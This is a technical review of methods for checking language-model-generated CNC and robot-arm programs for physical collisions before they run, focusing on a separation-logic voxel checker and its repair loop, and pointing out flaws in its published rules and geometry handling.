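# Checking machine-control code written by language models for physical collisions before it runs

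## Machine programs, collisions and what a formal check proves

Collision checking examines a machine-control program, before its first run, for moves that would bring solid bodies into unwanted contact. These programs drive robot arms and computer numerical control (CNC) machines, which cut parts out of metal, plastic or wood. Manufacturers have traditionally checked them with geometric simulation. Checking has become more urgent because language models now write the programs too. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys coding agents that write and repair code for robots, laboratories and industrial controllers, and notes that such code does not come with a test suite, as software usually does. Testing the code by running it is risky, because a wrong coordinate can drive a spinning steel cutter into another solid body. This risk has led to interest in checkers,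 programs that accept or reject generated code before it runs.

### How a CNC machine reads its program

In a milling machine, a motor-driven spindle turns a cutter while the machine moves cutter and workpiece relative to each other along three axes, X, Y and Z. Most such machines take their orders in G-code, a line-by-line command language. Each line consists of "words", a letter followed by a number, as Kramer, Proctor and Messina (2000), in *The NIST RS274NGC Interpreter*, set out in their manual for one dialect. Five lines are enough to cut a slot 3 mm deep down the middle of a block 100 mm long and 40 mm wide, with a cutter 10 mm across:

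```
G21 G90 G54
G00 X-10 Y20 Z5
G01 Z-3 F200
X110
G00 Z50
```

The first line sets the units to millimetres (G21), the coordinates to absolute (G90) and the zero point from which they are measured (G54). In the second line, G00 moves the cutter quickly, without cutting, until its tip is 10 mm to the left of the block and 5 mm above the block's top surface. G01 in the third line is a straight move at a set speed, here 200 mm per minute, and lowers the tip to 3 mm below the top surface, still beside the block. The fourth line has no G word, but a motion command stays in force until another replaces it, so X110 is also a G01 move. It takes the cutter through the block and out at the far end. The last line lifts the cutter away. A complete program would also load the tool, start the spindle and finish with an end command.

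The stock is the raw block from which the machine cuts the part. The fixture is whatever holds the stock in place, such as a vice, clamps or a plate. The cutter sits in a tool holder, a non-cutting body that is usually much wider than the cutter and must never touch the stock or fixture. The simulated machine in *MillBill* (2026), a system that plans machining jobs with a language model, has holders 40 mm across, which extend 15 mm beyond a 10 mm cutter on every side.

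The controller also needs the block's position. The operator measures the position of the block's zero point and stores it as the work offset, which the controller adds to every coordinate. With an offset of X300 Y150 Z-200, the second line sends the tip to X290 Y170 Z-195 in the machine's own coordinates. Changing the offset moves the whole path without changing the program's text. Similarly, the controller steers a point near the end of the holder until a separate command makes it add the cutter's length from a table.

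The five lines don't describe the stock, the fixture or the holder, so nobody can tell from them alone whether they are safe. If the operator swaps the vice for a clamp that grips the right-hand end of the block and rises 8 mm above it, the fourth line drives the cutter into the clamp. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (Lee, 2026) says that even G-code that has correct syntax and is faithful to the part should be checked, because fixtures and stock sizes change.

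### How a robot program differs

A program for a robot arm often does not specify the arm's path. In *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026), a tool that lets novices program an arm in plain language, the language model writes calls such as move_to(x,y,z) and open_gripper(). The coordinates give the position where the gripper should end up. A solver then works out the joint angles along the way, and the arm may be able to reach the same gripper position with its elbow up or down.

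Other systems use a motion planner, software that searches for a route around obstacles. A request to MoveIt, an open-source planning library, specifies either target joint angles or a new pose for the gripper, according to MoveIt's *Motion Planning* page. MoveIt returns a timed trajectory that keeps each joint within its speed and acceleration limits. Even a command for a straight line specifies only the tool's path. FZI's *Universal Robots (UR)*, a guide to one maker's arms, notes that each joint performs a more complicated motion to keep the tool on that line. The program doesn't specify the space the forearm moves through. A checker for robot code therefore has to examine the computed motion of the whole arm, and Kim and colleagues argue that many collisions can be found only in that motion.

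### The kinds of collision

A milling machine cuts by touching the material, so a check cannot forbid all contact. It has to identify which bodies touch and under which command. Contact between the cutter and the stock is normal during a G01 move. Contact between the cutter and a fixture, such as the clamp described above, is always a collision. Contact between the holder and the stock is also a collision, and it typically happens in deep, narrow pockets where the cutter fits but the wider holder does not.

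A small mistake can cause a fast move into stock. Deleting G01 from the third line of the example leaves the earlier G00 in force, so the next line sends the cutter through solid material at the machine's top speed. *MillBill*'s simulator treats fast moves as if they cut, so that such a move leaves a mark in the simulated part. Cutting too deep at a proper speed is a different fault, which machinists call a gouge. It ruins the part but usually does not damage the machine. Current models are fairly good at avoiding gouges (an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra left 94.3% of the target surface within 0.1 mm in the same simulator), but that score does not count contact with clamps or holders.

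A robot arm can also strike its surroundings, such as a table, a shelf, or the part it has just put down. When two machines share a space, they can collide even if each program is collision-free on its own, because the outcome depends on timing. The remaining kind of collision is between a machine and a person. Drawings of the workspace don't show people, and people move during the run, so a check made beforehand has no position to test against. Kim and colleagues instead look for motions that would be dangerous to anyone nearby, such as two links of the arm closing like scissors or a gripper moving fast in the direction its fingers point.

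### From code to verdict

Most checkers follow the same steps, and Lee's paper on G-code generation describes all of them, as a design without experiments so far. A language model writes the program. A parser turns the text into motion, resolving the persistent modes, units and offsets until every move has a definite start and end. The software then computes the space the tool will pass through on each move and tests it against a model of the workspace. If nothing overlaps, the code goes to the machine. Otherwise, the code goes back to the language model with the number of the offending line and the coordinates of a box around the overlap. Lee's design uses separation logic for the test, a logic for proving that parts of a program use separate memory. Other checkers use ordinary geometry or algebra.

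A body's swept volume is the space it passes through during a move. In the fourth line of the example, the 10 mm cutter travels 120 mm and, seen from above, sweeps a strip 10 mm wide with a half-circle at each end. The holder sweeps a wider strip higher up. If the cutter's strip misses the clamp, the cutter misses it at every moment of the move, so the check can ignore time.

On a grid, computing a swept volume takes only addition. Lee (2026), in *Separation Logic for Verifying Physical Collisions of CNC Programs*, divides the workspace into voxels, small cubes with whole-number coordinates, and uses the Minkowski sum, which adds every element of one set to every element of another:

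A ⊕ B = {a + b : a ∈ A, b ∈ B}

In a two-dimensional example, the path is the three cells (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0), and the tool fills the cells (0,0) and (0,1), measured from its own reference point. Adding each tool cell to each path cell gives the swept volume, a rectangle of six cells, three wide and two high.

Real machines do not follow the path exactly, because the drives lag behind their commands, the cutter bends and the spindle wobbles. Padding allows for these errors by using a second Minkowski sum to make the moving body thicker in the model than it is in reality. For an error of up to one cell in any direction, the sum adds the three-by-three square around the origin, so the six-cell rectangle grows to five by four, or 20 cells. A clamp in cell (3,0) is just outside the unpadded swept volume but inside the padded one, so the padded check rejects the move. If the clamp is in cell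 (4,0), the check accepts the move.

### Every moment, or a sample of moments

A simpler check computes where the machine is at a series of separate times and looks for overlaps at each. *RoboCritics* works this way, running its checks on a list of arm states, one per timestep. This method can miss a collision that happens between two samples. A cutter moving at 10,000 mm per minute, the top feed rate of the machine in *MillBill*, covers about 17 mm in a tenth of a second. If a 10 mm cutter passes straight through the position of an upright pin 4 mm thick, the two overlap for only 14 mm of travel, so samples a tenth of a second apart can fall on either side of the collision.

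Denser sampling helps less than one might expect, because a glancing contact can be as short as one likes. Let the cutter move from (0,0) to (100,0) and put the centre of the pin at (50, 6.9). The radii are 5 mm and 2 mm, so the bodies touch whenever their centres are at most 7 mm apart. With t running from 0 at the start of the move to 1 at the end, that condition is

(100t − 50)² + 6.9² ≤ 7²

and it holds for t between about 0.488 and 0.512, a little over 2 mm of travel. Solving the inequality covers every instant at once, and no choice of timestep enters into it. *MillBill*'s simulator uses a quadratic of this kind to find when a point of material lies within the cutter's radius. Samples can also support a proof if the checker adds a bound on what happens between them. At the speed above, no point of the cutter is ever more than about 8.4 mm from where it was at the nearest sample, so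 a clearance larger than that at every sample rules out a collision in the gaps.

### Soundness and false alarms

A checker is sound if it never accepts a program that collides in its model. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects every program is sound. The tradeoff is false alarms, in which the checker rejects programs that would not have collided.

Fast moves show how the two conflict. Kramer and colleagues describe G0 as a straight line on which all axes start and finish together. The open-source controller LinuxCNC also coordinates the axes, though it may round the corner between one move and the next. On other machines, each axis runs at its own speed until it reaches its target. If the axes are equally fast, a fast move from X0 Y0 to X100 Y40 then goes diagonally to X40 Y40 and continues along X. The straight line passes through X40 Y16, which is 24 mm away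 in Y, so a checker that assumes the straight line is unsound for such a machine.

Lee avoids the problem by treating the whole box between start and end as occupied for every G00 move. The box contains both routes, but it also contains a clamp at X80 Y5 that a 10 mm cutter would miss on either of them, so rejecting that move is a false alarm. Lee's companion paper on G-code generation describes its feedback as "zero-false-positive", which is true only in the sense that the reported voxels overlap in the model. Judged by how the actual machine moves, the box and the padding both produce false alarms by design. These are usually acceptable, because a needless rejection only makes the language model try again, while a wrong acceptance can wreck a spindle. But if a checker rejects too many good programs, users may thin the padding or switch the checker off.

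### What an accepted program is guaranteed to do

Soundness is relative to a model, and so is every guarantee built on it. If the workspace model, the motion model and the checker are right, then the stated property holds for every moment of the run. The full argument for fixed obstacles is short. Let K(t) be the space the real machine occupies at moment t, and O the space occupied by everything it must not touch. Let S be the padded swept volume the checker computed, and W the obstacles in its workspace model.

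- The workspace model is right if it includes every real obstacle: O ⊆ W.
- The motion model is right if the machine stays inside the computed volume: K(t) ⊆ S for every t.
- The checker is right if, when it reports no overlap, there is none: S ∩ W = ∅.

K(t) and O therefore never share a point. The stock shrinks as the cutter removes material, so the checker tests each move against the stock that earlier moves have left.

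Only the third condition can be settled by computation. The first two are claims about a particular machine on a particular day, which no proof about the model can establish. Li and colleagues make the same point about formal methods in general, whose guarantees are precise but hold only relative to a specification and a model of the system. If any of the conditions fails, as each can in practice, the conclusion is unsupported. The stated property may also be narrower than a user supposes. For example, "the cutter never meets the fixture" does not rule out a collision between the tool holder and the fixture.

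The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to rule out a real collision. For the slot program, it includes the checker, the parser's interpretation of the G-code dialect, the shape and position of the clamp, the measured work offset, the length and diameter in the tool table, and the controller that turns commands into motion. Kramer and colleagues acknowledge that the language treats acceleration and braking as instantaneous, so the padding must be large enough to cover any resulting deviation.

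The main attraction of the approach is that nobody has to trust the language model that wrote the program, or understand how it arrived at its coordinates, as long as something trustworthy examines the result. The model does have to be trusted if it also supplies the description of the workspace, because its mistakes then become premises of the proof. Ordinary data entry carries the same risk. The sample tool table in the manual by Kramer and colleagues mixes inches and millimetres, with one tool length given as 2.0 and another as 173.740, and the manual makes the user responsible for matching the units to the program. If a checker read the 2.0 as millimetres, its proof would apply to a tool 2 mm long instead of 2 inches.

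## A separation-logic checker for CNC programs

Yeonseok Lee's May 2026 paper on CNC programs takes its collision test from software verification. Programs often fail because two of their parts use the same memory cell without coordination. Separation logic is a way to prove that this cannot happen. Lee treats a milling machine's workspace as memory, so two bodies occupying the same space are treated like two parts of a program claiming the same memory cell.

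### Separation logic

The logic extends a system that the computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed in 1969. A Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, means that if the precondition P holds before the command C runs, then C runs without a fault and the postcondition Q holds afterwards. For example, {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4} is true. To prove something about a whole program, one proves a triple for each command and checks that each postcondition implies the next command's precondition.

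Hoare's system works well for plain numbers but badly for pointers, which are variables that hold the address of a memory cell. The notation x ↦ 5 means "x holds the address of a cell that contains 5". If x ↦ 5 and y ↦ 5 are both true and the program stores 7 in the cell at x, the cell at y still contains 5 only if x and y are different addresses. An ordinary "and" doesn't specify whether they are. O'Hearn, one of the inventors of separation logic, describes this in the review *Separation Logic* (2019) as the main obstacle to earlier proofs, because one change to memory could alter the value of many expressions that had no visible connection with it.

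The separating conjunction, written as a star, removes the ambiguity. P * Q is true of a memory if the memory can be split into two parts that share no address, with P true of one part and Q true of the other. So x ↦ 5 * y ↦ 5 can only describe two different cells, and storing 7 at x gives x ↦ 7 * y ↦ 5 without a separate proof that x and y differ. The formula x ↦ 5 * x ↦ 5 is always false, because one cell cannot be in both parts.

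The frame rule then extends a proof about a small piece of memory to a larger one:

from {P} C {Q}, infer {P * R} C {Q * R}

Here R, the frame, describes memory that C does not touch. O'Hearn's example is a procedure that deletes a tree of linked records by calling itself on the left branch, then on the right branch, and then deleting the root. Its specification mentions only the cells of the tree it receives. When the procedure deletes the left branch, the right branch is the frame, and the rule guarantees that the call leaves it unchanged. One short specification therefore covers every call, however large the surrounding memory is.

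### The workspace as a memory

Lee's spatial heap is a function that gives each voxel one of four states: Tool, Environment, Stock or Empty. Environment covers the fixture and any other obstacle. The formula R(C, θ) says that the heap consists of exactly the voxels in the set C, all in state θ. With the tool in voxel 0 and a clamp in voxels 8 and 9, the heap satisfies

R({0}, Tool) * R({8, 9}, Environment)

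This formula is false if the tool's set and the clamp's set share a voxel. Lee calls such an overlap a spatial data race, after the programming error in which two threads use the same memory without coordinating.

A parser first converts G-code into sets of voxels so that the logic can be applied. It multiplies each coordinate by a scaling factor and rounds down, so at ten voxels per millimetre X12.345 becomes 123. For a G01 move, it traces the path with Bresenham's algorithm, which draws straight lines on a grid. The algorithm advances one cell at a time along the axis with the furthest to go, and on the other axes it rounds the line's position to the nearest whole number. For a G00 move, the parser takes the whole box between start and end. It then adds the tool's shape by a Minkowski sum to get the swept volume, V_path.

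The prover, the part that applies the logic, receives only these finished sets, with no variables, speeds or trigonometry. Lee presents this division as a strength, because logics that reason about unknown addresses and arithmetic quickly become intractable, but it also means the proof doesn't check any of the geometry.

### The rules for G00 and G01

Write V_start and V_final for the voxels that the tool fills at the beginning and end of a move, and C_env, C_stock and C_empty for the voxels in the other three states. The backslash removes one set from another. A fast move is allowed if

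V_path ∩ (C_env ∪ C_stock) = ∅

and the rule then supplies this triple:

{R(V_start, Tool) * R(V_path \ V_start, Empty) * R(C_env, Environment)}
G00
{R(V_final, Tool) * R(V_path \ V_final, Empty) * R(C_env, Environment)}

In words, before the move the tool occupies its starting voxels and the rest of its path is empty. Afterwards the tool occupies its final voxels, the rest of the path, including its starting voxels, is empty, and the fixture has not changed.

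A cutting move may also pass through stock:

V_path \ V_start ⊆ C_stock ∪ C_empty

Its postcondition reduces the stock to C_stock \ V_path, so later moves are checked against the material that remains. Both rules reject any contact with the environment.

Lee demonstrates them on a workspace with a single axis and eleven voxels, numbered 0 to 10. The tool is one voxel wide and starts at 0. The stock fills voxels 4 to 6, and a clamp fills 8 and 9. The program has three lines:

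```
N10 G00 X3
N20 G01 X6 F100
N30 G00 X9
```

The first move sweeps voxels 0 to 3. Voxels 1, 2 and 3 are empty, so the prover accepts the move and updates the tool's position to 3. The second move passes through voxels 4, 5 and 6, which are all stock that a G01 move may cut. The third is a deliberate mistake, a fast move from 6 to 9. The clamp occupies voxels 8 and 9, so the prover rejects the program before the machine moves.

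The G01 rule contains an error that one more line would have exposed. If the tool, now at 6, made a cutting move to X7, which is empty, the move would be harmless and would satisfy the condition. But the paper's postcondition lists the empty voxels as C_empty ∪ (V_path \ V_final), and voxel 7 was already in C_empty. Voxel 7 therefore appears as both Tool and Empty, which makes the postcondition false under Lee's axiom about overlapping sets. Any statement can be derived from a false one, so a prover that applied the rules literally could then accept N30, the move into the clamp.

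Any G01 move that ends in air triggers this problem, including the third and fourth lines of the slot program in the previous section. The rule has the same form in Lee's later paper on G-code generation. Removing V_final from the whole set of empty voxels fixes the problem.

Lee also defines each command directly, by listing the new state of every voxel, and that definition handles the move to X7 correctly. A third version, written as a loop over voxels, has a different fault because it empties only the voxels that held stock. After N20, it would leave voxel 3, where the cut began, marked as Tool, and a later fast move back across that voxel would fail.

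These faults are easy to fix, and a programmer who implemented the direct definition would never run into them. They matter because a logic is useful only if its rules can be trusted. The G01 rule as printed could not have passed a check by a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. Researchers often use proof assistants to verify important software. O'Hearn cites a file system verified this way, with 31,000 lines of code and proof combined, while a similar unverified one has 3,000 lines of C.

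### Testing the geometry

Even with the rules repaired, the checker is sound only if the parser's sets contain everything the tool passes through. The examples that follow are not Lee's.

Suppose a point tool makes a cutting move from (0,0) to (3,1). Bresenham's algorithm returns the voxels (0,0), (1,0), (2,1) and (3,1). Because the parser rounds down, voxel (2,0) contains every point with X between 2 and 3 and Y between 0 and 1. The tool passes through that voxel for the last third of the move, as Y rises from 0.67 to 1. The algorithm omits the voxel, so the checker would accept a program that drives the tool through a fixture there. Bresenham's algorithm is meant to draw a thin line that looks right, which requires only one cell for each step along the longer axis.

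Other algorithms list every cell that a line enters. The algorithm in Amanatides and Woo's *A Fast Voxel Traversal Algorithm for Ray Tracing* steps from each voxel to its neighbour, using two comparisons and one addition per step. Red Blob Games' *line drawing*, a tutorial for game programmers, describes the idea as tracking which grid edges the line crosses next. In the example, this method goes from (0,0) to (1,0) to (2,0) before reaching (3,1). Lee's parser could use it in place of Bresenham's algorithm with little overhead. The parser would still need a rule for lines that pass exactly through a corner, and the safe rule is to include all the voxels that meet there.

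Rounding causes a separate error when the parser adds the tool's shape. Suppose the tool is 0.9 mm wide and its left edge moves to X3.9 on a 1 mm grid. The tool covers X3.9 to X4.8, which is mostly in voxel 4. The parser rounds the position down to 3 and represents the tool's shape as the single voxel 0, so it places the tool only in voxel 3 + 0 = 3, and the checker misses a fixture in voxel 4. In general, rounding two numbers down before adding them can give a result one less than rounding down their sum.

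Padding of one voxel would catch both collisions. Lee does include padding, but the May paper defines it as the voxels whose distance from the origin is strictly less than ε on every axis. With ε = 1, the only such voxel is the origin itself, and the padding adds nothing. The algorithm in the same paper that compiles G-code into logical commands leaves padding out altogether. Lee's later paper corrects both points. Its padding set contains voxels at a distance of at most ε, which makes 27 voxels for ε = 1 in three dimensions, and the swept volume becomes

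V_path = path ⊕ V_tool ⊕ B_ε

where B_ε is the padding set. This closes the gap at (2,0), but rounding errors then use up part of the margin meant for the machine's own errors. Someone who measures a machine's error as 1 mm and sets the padding to 1 mm has therefore set it too low.

### What counts as removed

The corrected padding creates a new problem in the G01 rule, which uses the same set, V_path, both to look for obstacles and to delete stock. Padding enlarges the set, which is right for obstacles but makes the model delete material the cutter never reached.

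In the same one-dimensional workspace, now without the clamp, the stock fills voxels 4 to 9 and the padding is one voxel. A cutting move from X3 to X6 has the padded swept volume {2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7}, so the model keeps stock only in voxels 8 and 9, although voxel 7 is still solid metal on the machine. The program then withdraws the tool to X3 and makes a fast move back to X6. This move has the same padded volume, which contains no stock in the model, so the checker accepts it. The padding was supposed to guarantee one clear voxel beyond the end of every fast move, but voxel 7 is not clear. If the drives overshoot by the amount the padding allows for, the tool hits metal at full speed.

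A sound checker must overestimate the space that the tool may enter and underestimate the material that it has removed. For a cutter 10 mm wide with an error of 1 mm either way, the checker should test a strip 12 mm wide for obstacles but delete a strip only 8 mm wide from the stock. It therefore overestimates the remaining stock and will raise false alarms for some fast moves close to a freshly cut wall.

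Rounding bodies outward also causes a problem where a clamp touches the stock it holds. If they meet at X99.6, both partly fill voxel 99, so rounding puts that voxel in both sets. The precondition for the whole program is then false before the first move. Lee defines a triple as valid if the command behaves correctly from every state that satisfies the precondition. No state satisfies a false precondition, so every command passes. The setup software has to assign each shared voxel to one body, preferably the clamp, and confirm that the sets are disjoint before any proof starts.

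The single Tool state is also a problem because the spatial heap cannot distinguish the cutter from its holder. Suppose a 10 mm cutter projects 50 mm from a holder 40 mm wide, and a program commands a G01 plunge to 60 mm below the top of a solid block. The plunge would drive the holder 10 mm into the metal. If V_tool includes the holder, the G01 rule permits all of its voxels to pass through stock, and the model records a hole 40 mm across. If V_tool excludes the holder, the checker never examines it and also misses collisions between the holder and a clamp.

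A fifth state would solve this. The parser would compute two swept volumes, and the rule for G01 would require the holder's volume to avoid both stock and environment, as it must during a fast move. The G01 rule also has no condition on the spindle, so the model counts pushing a stationary cutter into a steel block as an ordinary cut, even though this breaks the cutter.

### Fast moves and the bounding box

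Lee's box for G00 moves allows for axes that finish at different times. Autodesk's *High Feedrate Mode reference*, a help page for the company's machining software, says that most machines move this way and that the resulting bend, or dogleg, can carry the tool into a raised part of the workpiece that a straight line would clear. Siemens' *NX Machine tool makes rapids into doglegs*, a support article, says that the company's NX planning software shows a straight line instead of the bend because it cannot predict what the controller will do.

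Beckhoff's *Rapid traverse G00* describes a controller that, like LinuxCNC, makes fast moves in a straight line. For such machines, the box is much larger than it needs to be. On a diagonal move of 100 mm in both X and Y, a 10 mm cutter covers about 1,500 square millimetres seen from above, while the box without padding covers about 12,000.

Suppose the cutter in the slot program starts at X200 Y100 Z100, and the clamp on the right-hand end of the block rises 8 mm above the top surface. The first move is G00 X-10 Y20 Z5. On a machine that moves in a straight line, the cutter is still about 50 mm above the block when it passes over the clamp. On a machine that moves each axis independently at the same speed, the cutter reaches Y20 and Z5 while X is still at 105, then travels left at a height of 5 mm and hits the clamp. Lee's box rejects the program in both cases, which prevents a crash on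 the second machine but is a false alarm on the first.

Programs that follow good practice would seldom trigger this false alarm. Siemens advises raising the tool to a safe height before any fast sideways move. The box for a level move is flat, so at Z50 it passes above the clamp whatever route the axes take. A language model could follow the same convention and add almost no machining time.

Siemens and Autodesk also suggest writing the fast move as a G01 at very high speed, because controllers keep G01 moves straight. Under Lee's rules, the checker would treat this move as a cut and allow it to pass through stock, even though it was not meant to cut anything. A checker for programs written this way would also have to check the feed rate and apply the G00 rule to any G01 move too fast for cutting.

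The box also doesn't account for the rounded corners that LinuxCNC can produce between fast moves. If one move runs along X from (0,0) to (100,0) and the next along Y to (100,100), each box is a straight line before the tool's shape is added. A rounded corner might pass through (98,2), which is on neither line. The padding must be at least as large as the rounding that the controller's settings allow.

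### The size of the grid

A workspace of 600 by 400 by 450 mm, typical of a mid-sized milling machine, contains 1.08 × 10⁸ voxels at a spacing of 1 mm and 1.08 × 10¹¹ at 0.1 mm. The four possible states of a voxel fit into two bits, so a plain array takes 27 megabytes at 1 mm and 27 gigabytes at 0.1 mm.

As the voxels get smaller, the work for each move grows faster than the array. A cutter 10 mm wide and 50 mm long fills about 3,900 voxels at 1 mm. The 120 mm cut in the slot program has 121 positions, so a direct Minkowski sum takes about 475,000 additions. At 0.1 mm, the cutter fills 3.9 million voxels and the path has 1,201 positions, so one line of G-code takes 4.7 billion additions. Real programs can have hundreds of thousands of lines. A better parser could sweep only the surface of the tool, and a tree structure could store large uniform regions as single entries.

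Lee acknowledges that the number of states may explode as workspaces grow and precision rises, and proposes to investigate better data structures for voxel grids. Neither paper reports timings for an implementation, so no measurements support Lee's claim that the method avoids the computational burden of geometric simulation. The claim is also doubtful, because computing swept volumes is a large part of what a simulator does, and Lee's method still has to compute them in the parser.

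A coarse voxel grid may be good enough for many jobs. If the checker rounds every body outward and removed material inward, larger voxels do not make it unsound. They only produce more false alarms, because a tool that clears a surface by half a millimetre may share a voxel with it. Clamps usually allow several millimetres of clearance, but a 19 mm holder fits a 20 mm pocket so closely that a checker with a 1 mm grid would reject a program that runs safely. Exact geometric formulas, such as those in *MillBill*, avoid the need to choose a voxel size.

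### Five axes

Lee extends the method to one common type of five-axis machine, in which the tool moves along X, Y and Z and a table rotates the stock about two more axes. The parser computes one swept volume for the tool and one for the rotating stock. In a fast move, the two volumes must not meet each other or the environment. In a cutting move, their overlap counts as material removed. The prover still receives only sets of voxels, so it doesn't have to handle sines or cosines.

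The extension makes the problems above harder. In Lee's worked example, the table turns the voxel at (10,0,0) through 90 degrees, and the parser follows a quarter-circle of radius 10, which is the path of one corner of the voxel. The opposite corner, at (11,1), is √122 ≈ 11.05 from the axis and passes through the voxel at (0,11), which the smaller arc never enters. To include that voxel, the parser has to rotate whole cubes or pad the result.

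Swept volumes also leave out time, which can cause errors when more than one body moves. Here the tool and the stock may pass through the same spot at different moments without ever touching, yet their swept volumes overlap. The overlap causes a false alarm in a fast move, and in a cut it makes the model delete stock that the tool never reached. The padding example has the same kind of error, but this one may be many millimetres. Splitting each move into short pieces would reduce it.

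Lee's rule also treats the environment as fixed, but the clamps on such a machine are bolted to the table and turn with it. After a 90-degree turn, the model would still show them in their old position.

### What the logic adds

Once every position is a concrete set of voxels, checking a fast move means testing whether two sets overlap. This test takes one line in most programming languages, and the G00 rule includes it as an ordinary condition before using the separating conjunction, which raises the question of what separation logic contributes.

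Lee's main answer is local reasoning, in which the frame rule lets the prover check only the voxels along the tool's path and take the rest of the workspace as given. This also fits Lee's aim of repeating fewer tests when a setup changes. A program's footprint is the union of all its swept volumes. If an operator replaces the vice with a clamp that lies wholly outside the footprint, the old proof still holds. This would be useful to a shop that runs the same part on several fixtures.

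But a program that tests V_path against the clamp by set intersection doesn't check distant voxels either, and it can store a footprint as easily as a prover can. Lee's formulas also need a small repair before the frame rule applies to them. R(C, θ) is true only of a heap with exactly the voxels in C, and Lee's assert command tests the whole heap it is given. Read literally, the assertion for N10 is false in a workspace of eleven voxels because it mentions only voxels 0 to 3. Adding "* true" (meaning "and anything else") to each assertion fixes this, and Lee does so in one postcondition.

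In software, the frame rule lets an analyser prove a procedure once and reuse the result wherever the program calls it. O'Hearn relates that an early analyser that explored whole programs from their starting point could handle about 10,000 lines. Its successors derived a small specification for each procedure separately and combined the results, and they could handle a 3-million-line portion of Linux. Most G-code has no results to reuse, because each line runs once, at fixed coordinates.

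Separation logic can also handle cases that are impossible to list in full. *SEAL* (Brablec, Dacík and Vojnar, 2026) presents an analyser for programs that build linked lists of unlimited length. The tool reasons with formulas that describe a list of any length, and passes them to a general solver. Only four analysers in the competition it entered could verify programs of this kind. Lee's workspace, by contrast, is finite and fully known before the prover runs, so checking is simple and makes little use of separation logic.

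Some machine programs repeat the same operation, as when a program for a plate with 200 holes runs the same drilling cycle 200 times. One could prove once that the cycle is safe at any position (x, y) where a certain column of voxels contains only stock or air, and then check that column for each hole. This would require a formula that keeps x and y as variables, but Lee's parser replaces all variables with numbers before the checker applies the logic.

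Lee also answers that the logic extends to several tools working at once, because separation logic already has rules for parallel programs that pass memory to one another. With several tools, the order of events is not fixed in advance, so a single list of swept volumes no longer describes the run. This is a better reason to use the logic than any that applies to one machine with one tool, where a programmer could replace the prover with a set library and lose no guarantee.

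## Feeding failed proofs back to the language model

Lee's second paper, also from May 2026, connects the checker to a language model that writes G-code and repairs it when a proof fails. The code-writing part comes from GLLM, an earlier system that had a repair loop but did not check for collisions with fixtures.

### GLLM

*GLLM* (Abdelaal, Lokadjaja and Engert, 2025) describes a tool that turns requests in ordinary language into G-code. It uses StarCoder-3B, a small open model for writing code, further trained on code from public repositories, including G-code. The model first extracts parameters from the request, such as workpiece size, depth of cut and tool path. The tool prompts the user for any missing parameters, then shows a drawing of the path for the user to confirm. It can also look up passages in PDF manuals and add them to the model's input (retrieval-augmented generation).

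The model's program then has to pass several tests. One compares every command with a list of valid ones, so it would catch G022 written for G02. Others check for commands after the end of the program, fast moves during cutting, and sideways moves below a safe height during drilling. The last test compares the program's path with the path the user confirmed. If the program fails a test, the error goes back to the model, for up to a fixed number of rounds.

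Abdelaal and colleagues tried four models on six tasks, five times each: milling a square, a hexagon, an irregular shape, a circle, and a pocket with two round islands, and drilling a grid of holes. Given the user's original request, the two best models succeeded about 80% of the time. Retrieval made all four models worse. When the prompt contained the extracted parameters in a fixed format, the success rate was 100% on most tasks.

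However, a program counts as a success here if it passes GLLM's own tests, so the successes may include programs with errors that the tests miss. None of the tests involves a clamp or a vice.

### Why a similar path can still collide

GLLM's path comparison uses the Hausdorff distance. For each point of one path, it finds the nearest point of the other, and then it takes the largest of these distances in either direction:

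H(A, B) = max { max over a in A of min over b in B of |a − b|, max over b in B of min over a in A of |a − b| }

If H is 1 mm, no point of either path is more than 1 mm from the other path. GLLM compares the program's path with the user's path, which nobody has checked for obstacles, although Lee describes this as a comparison with safe trajectories. If the user's path runs through a clamp, a program that matches it exactly will too.

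The algorithm as printed has two further gaps. It reads only X and Y, so it treats a cut 3 mm deep the same as one 30 mm deep. It also ignores the order of the points. Suppose the user wants the outline of a square with corners at (0,0), (100,0), (100,100) and (0,100), and the program visits the first corner, then the third, the second and the fourth. The two sets of points are identical, so the distance is zero, but two of the moves cross the middle of the square and would hit a clamp there.

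The Hausdorff distance could support a proof if the reference path had a known clearance. If a tool following the reference stays at least 8 mm from every obstacle, and the new path stays within 1 mm of the reference in all three dimensions, the new path has at least 7 mm of clearance. But establishing the 8 mm would first require a collision check, which GLLM lacks.

### Reading the workspace from a CAD file

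Before the language model writes anything, Lee's software reads the geometry of the workspace from a CAD file and adds the obstacles to the prompt. The file is in STEP, a standard text format for exchanging three-dimensional models, which describes a solid by its faces, such as planes and cylinders. Lee reads the file with OpenCASCADE, an open-source geometry library, and publishes the Python code in full. The code records the type of each face and, for a cylinder or a sphere, a radius and the coordinates of a centre.

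These records are not enough to build a workspace model. A cylinder's "centre" is only a point on its axis. The code does not record the direction of the axis or the length of the cylinder, so a pin 10 mm high and one 200 mm high produce the same entry. It also doesn't record which side of the surface is solid. A 2 mm safety margin should enlarge a post of radius 20 mm to 22 mm but shrink a hole of the same radius to 18 mm. If the software mistook the hole for a post, the workspace model would show the hole as solid metal and the metal around it as empty space.

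The code records no numbers for planes, so a rectangular vice jaw would appear in the report as six flat surfaces without a position or size. But Lee says the clamps listed in the example prompt come directly from this extraction.

Lee demonstrates the code on a test part published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The report lists 139 faces, and the sixth is a cylinder with a radius of 20 mm. Elsewhere, the paper uses the same cylinder as an example of a fixture, although the file describes a part to be made. Nothing in the output distinguishes part, stock and fixture, which the checker must treat differently. The output also uses the drawing's coordinates, so someone still has to enter the position of each object on the machine.

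The printed code leaves out information that is in the file. *MillBill*'s software measures a hole's diameter and depth from its cylindrical faces and determines whether the hole goes all the way through.

### Padded obstacles in the prompt

The prompt gives the model the limits of the machine's travel, the size of the tool, and a box around the stock and each fixture. Lee enlarges the obstacles first, by 2 mm in the example. This should lead the model to leave enough clearance on the first attempt and so reduce the number of repairs.

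Read literally, though, the paper applies the margin twice. The enlarged obstacles go into both the prompt and the checker's spatial heap, and the checker then also pads the tool. Suppose a clamp begins at X100. The prompt lists it as beginning at X98, so the model stops the edge of the cutter at X97. The checker pads the cutter to X99, compares it with an obstacle that begins at X98, and rejects the move, even though the move follows the prompt and the real clearance is 3 mm, more than the 2 mm margin. Storing the obstacles in the heap at their true size would solve this.

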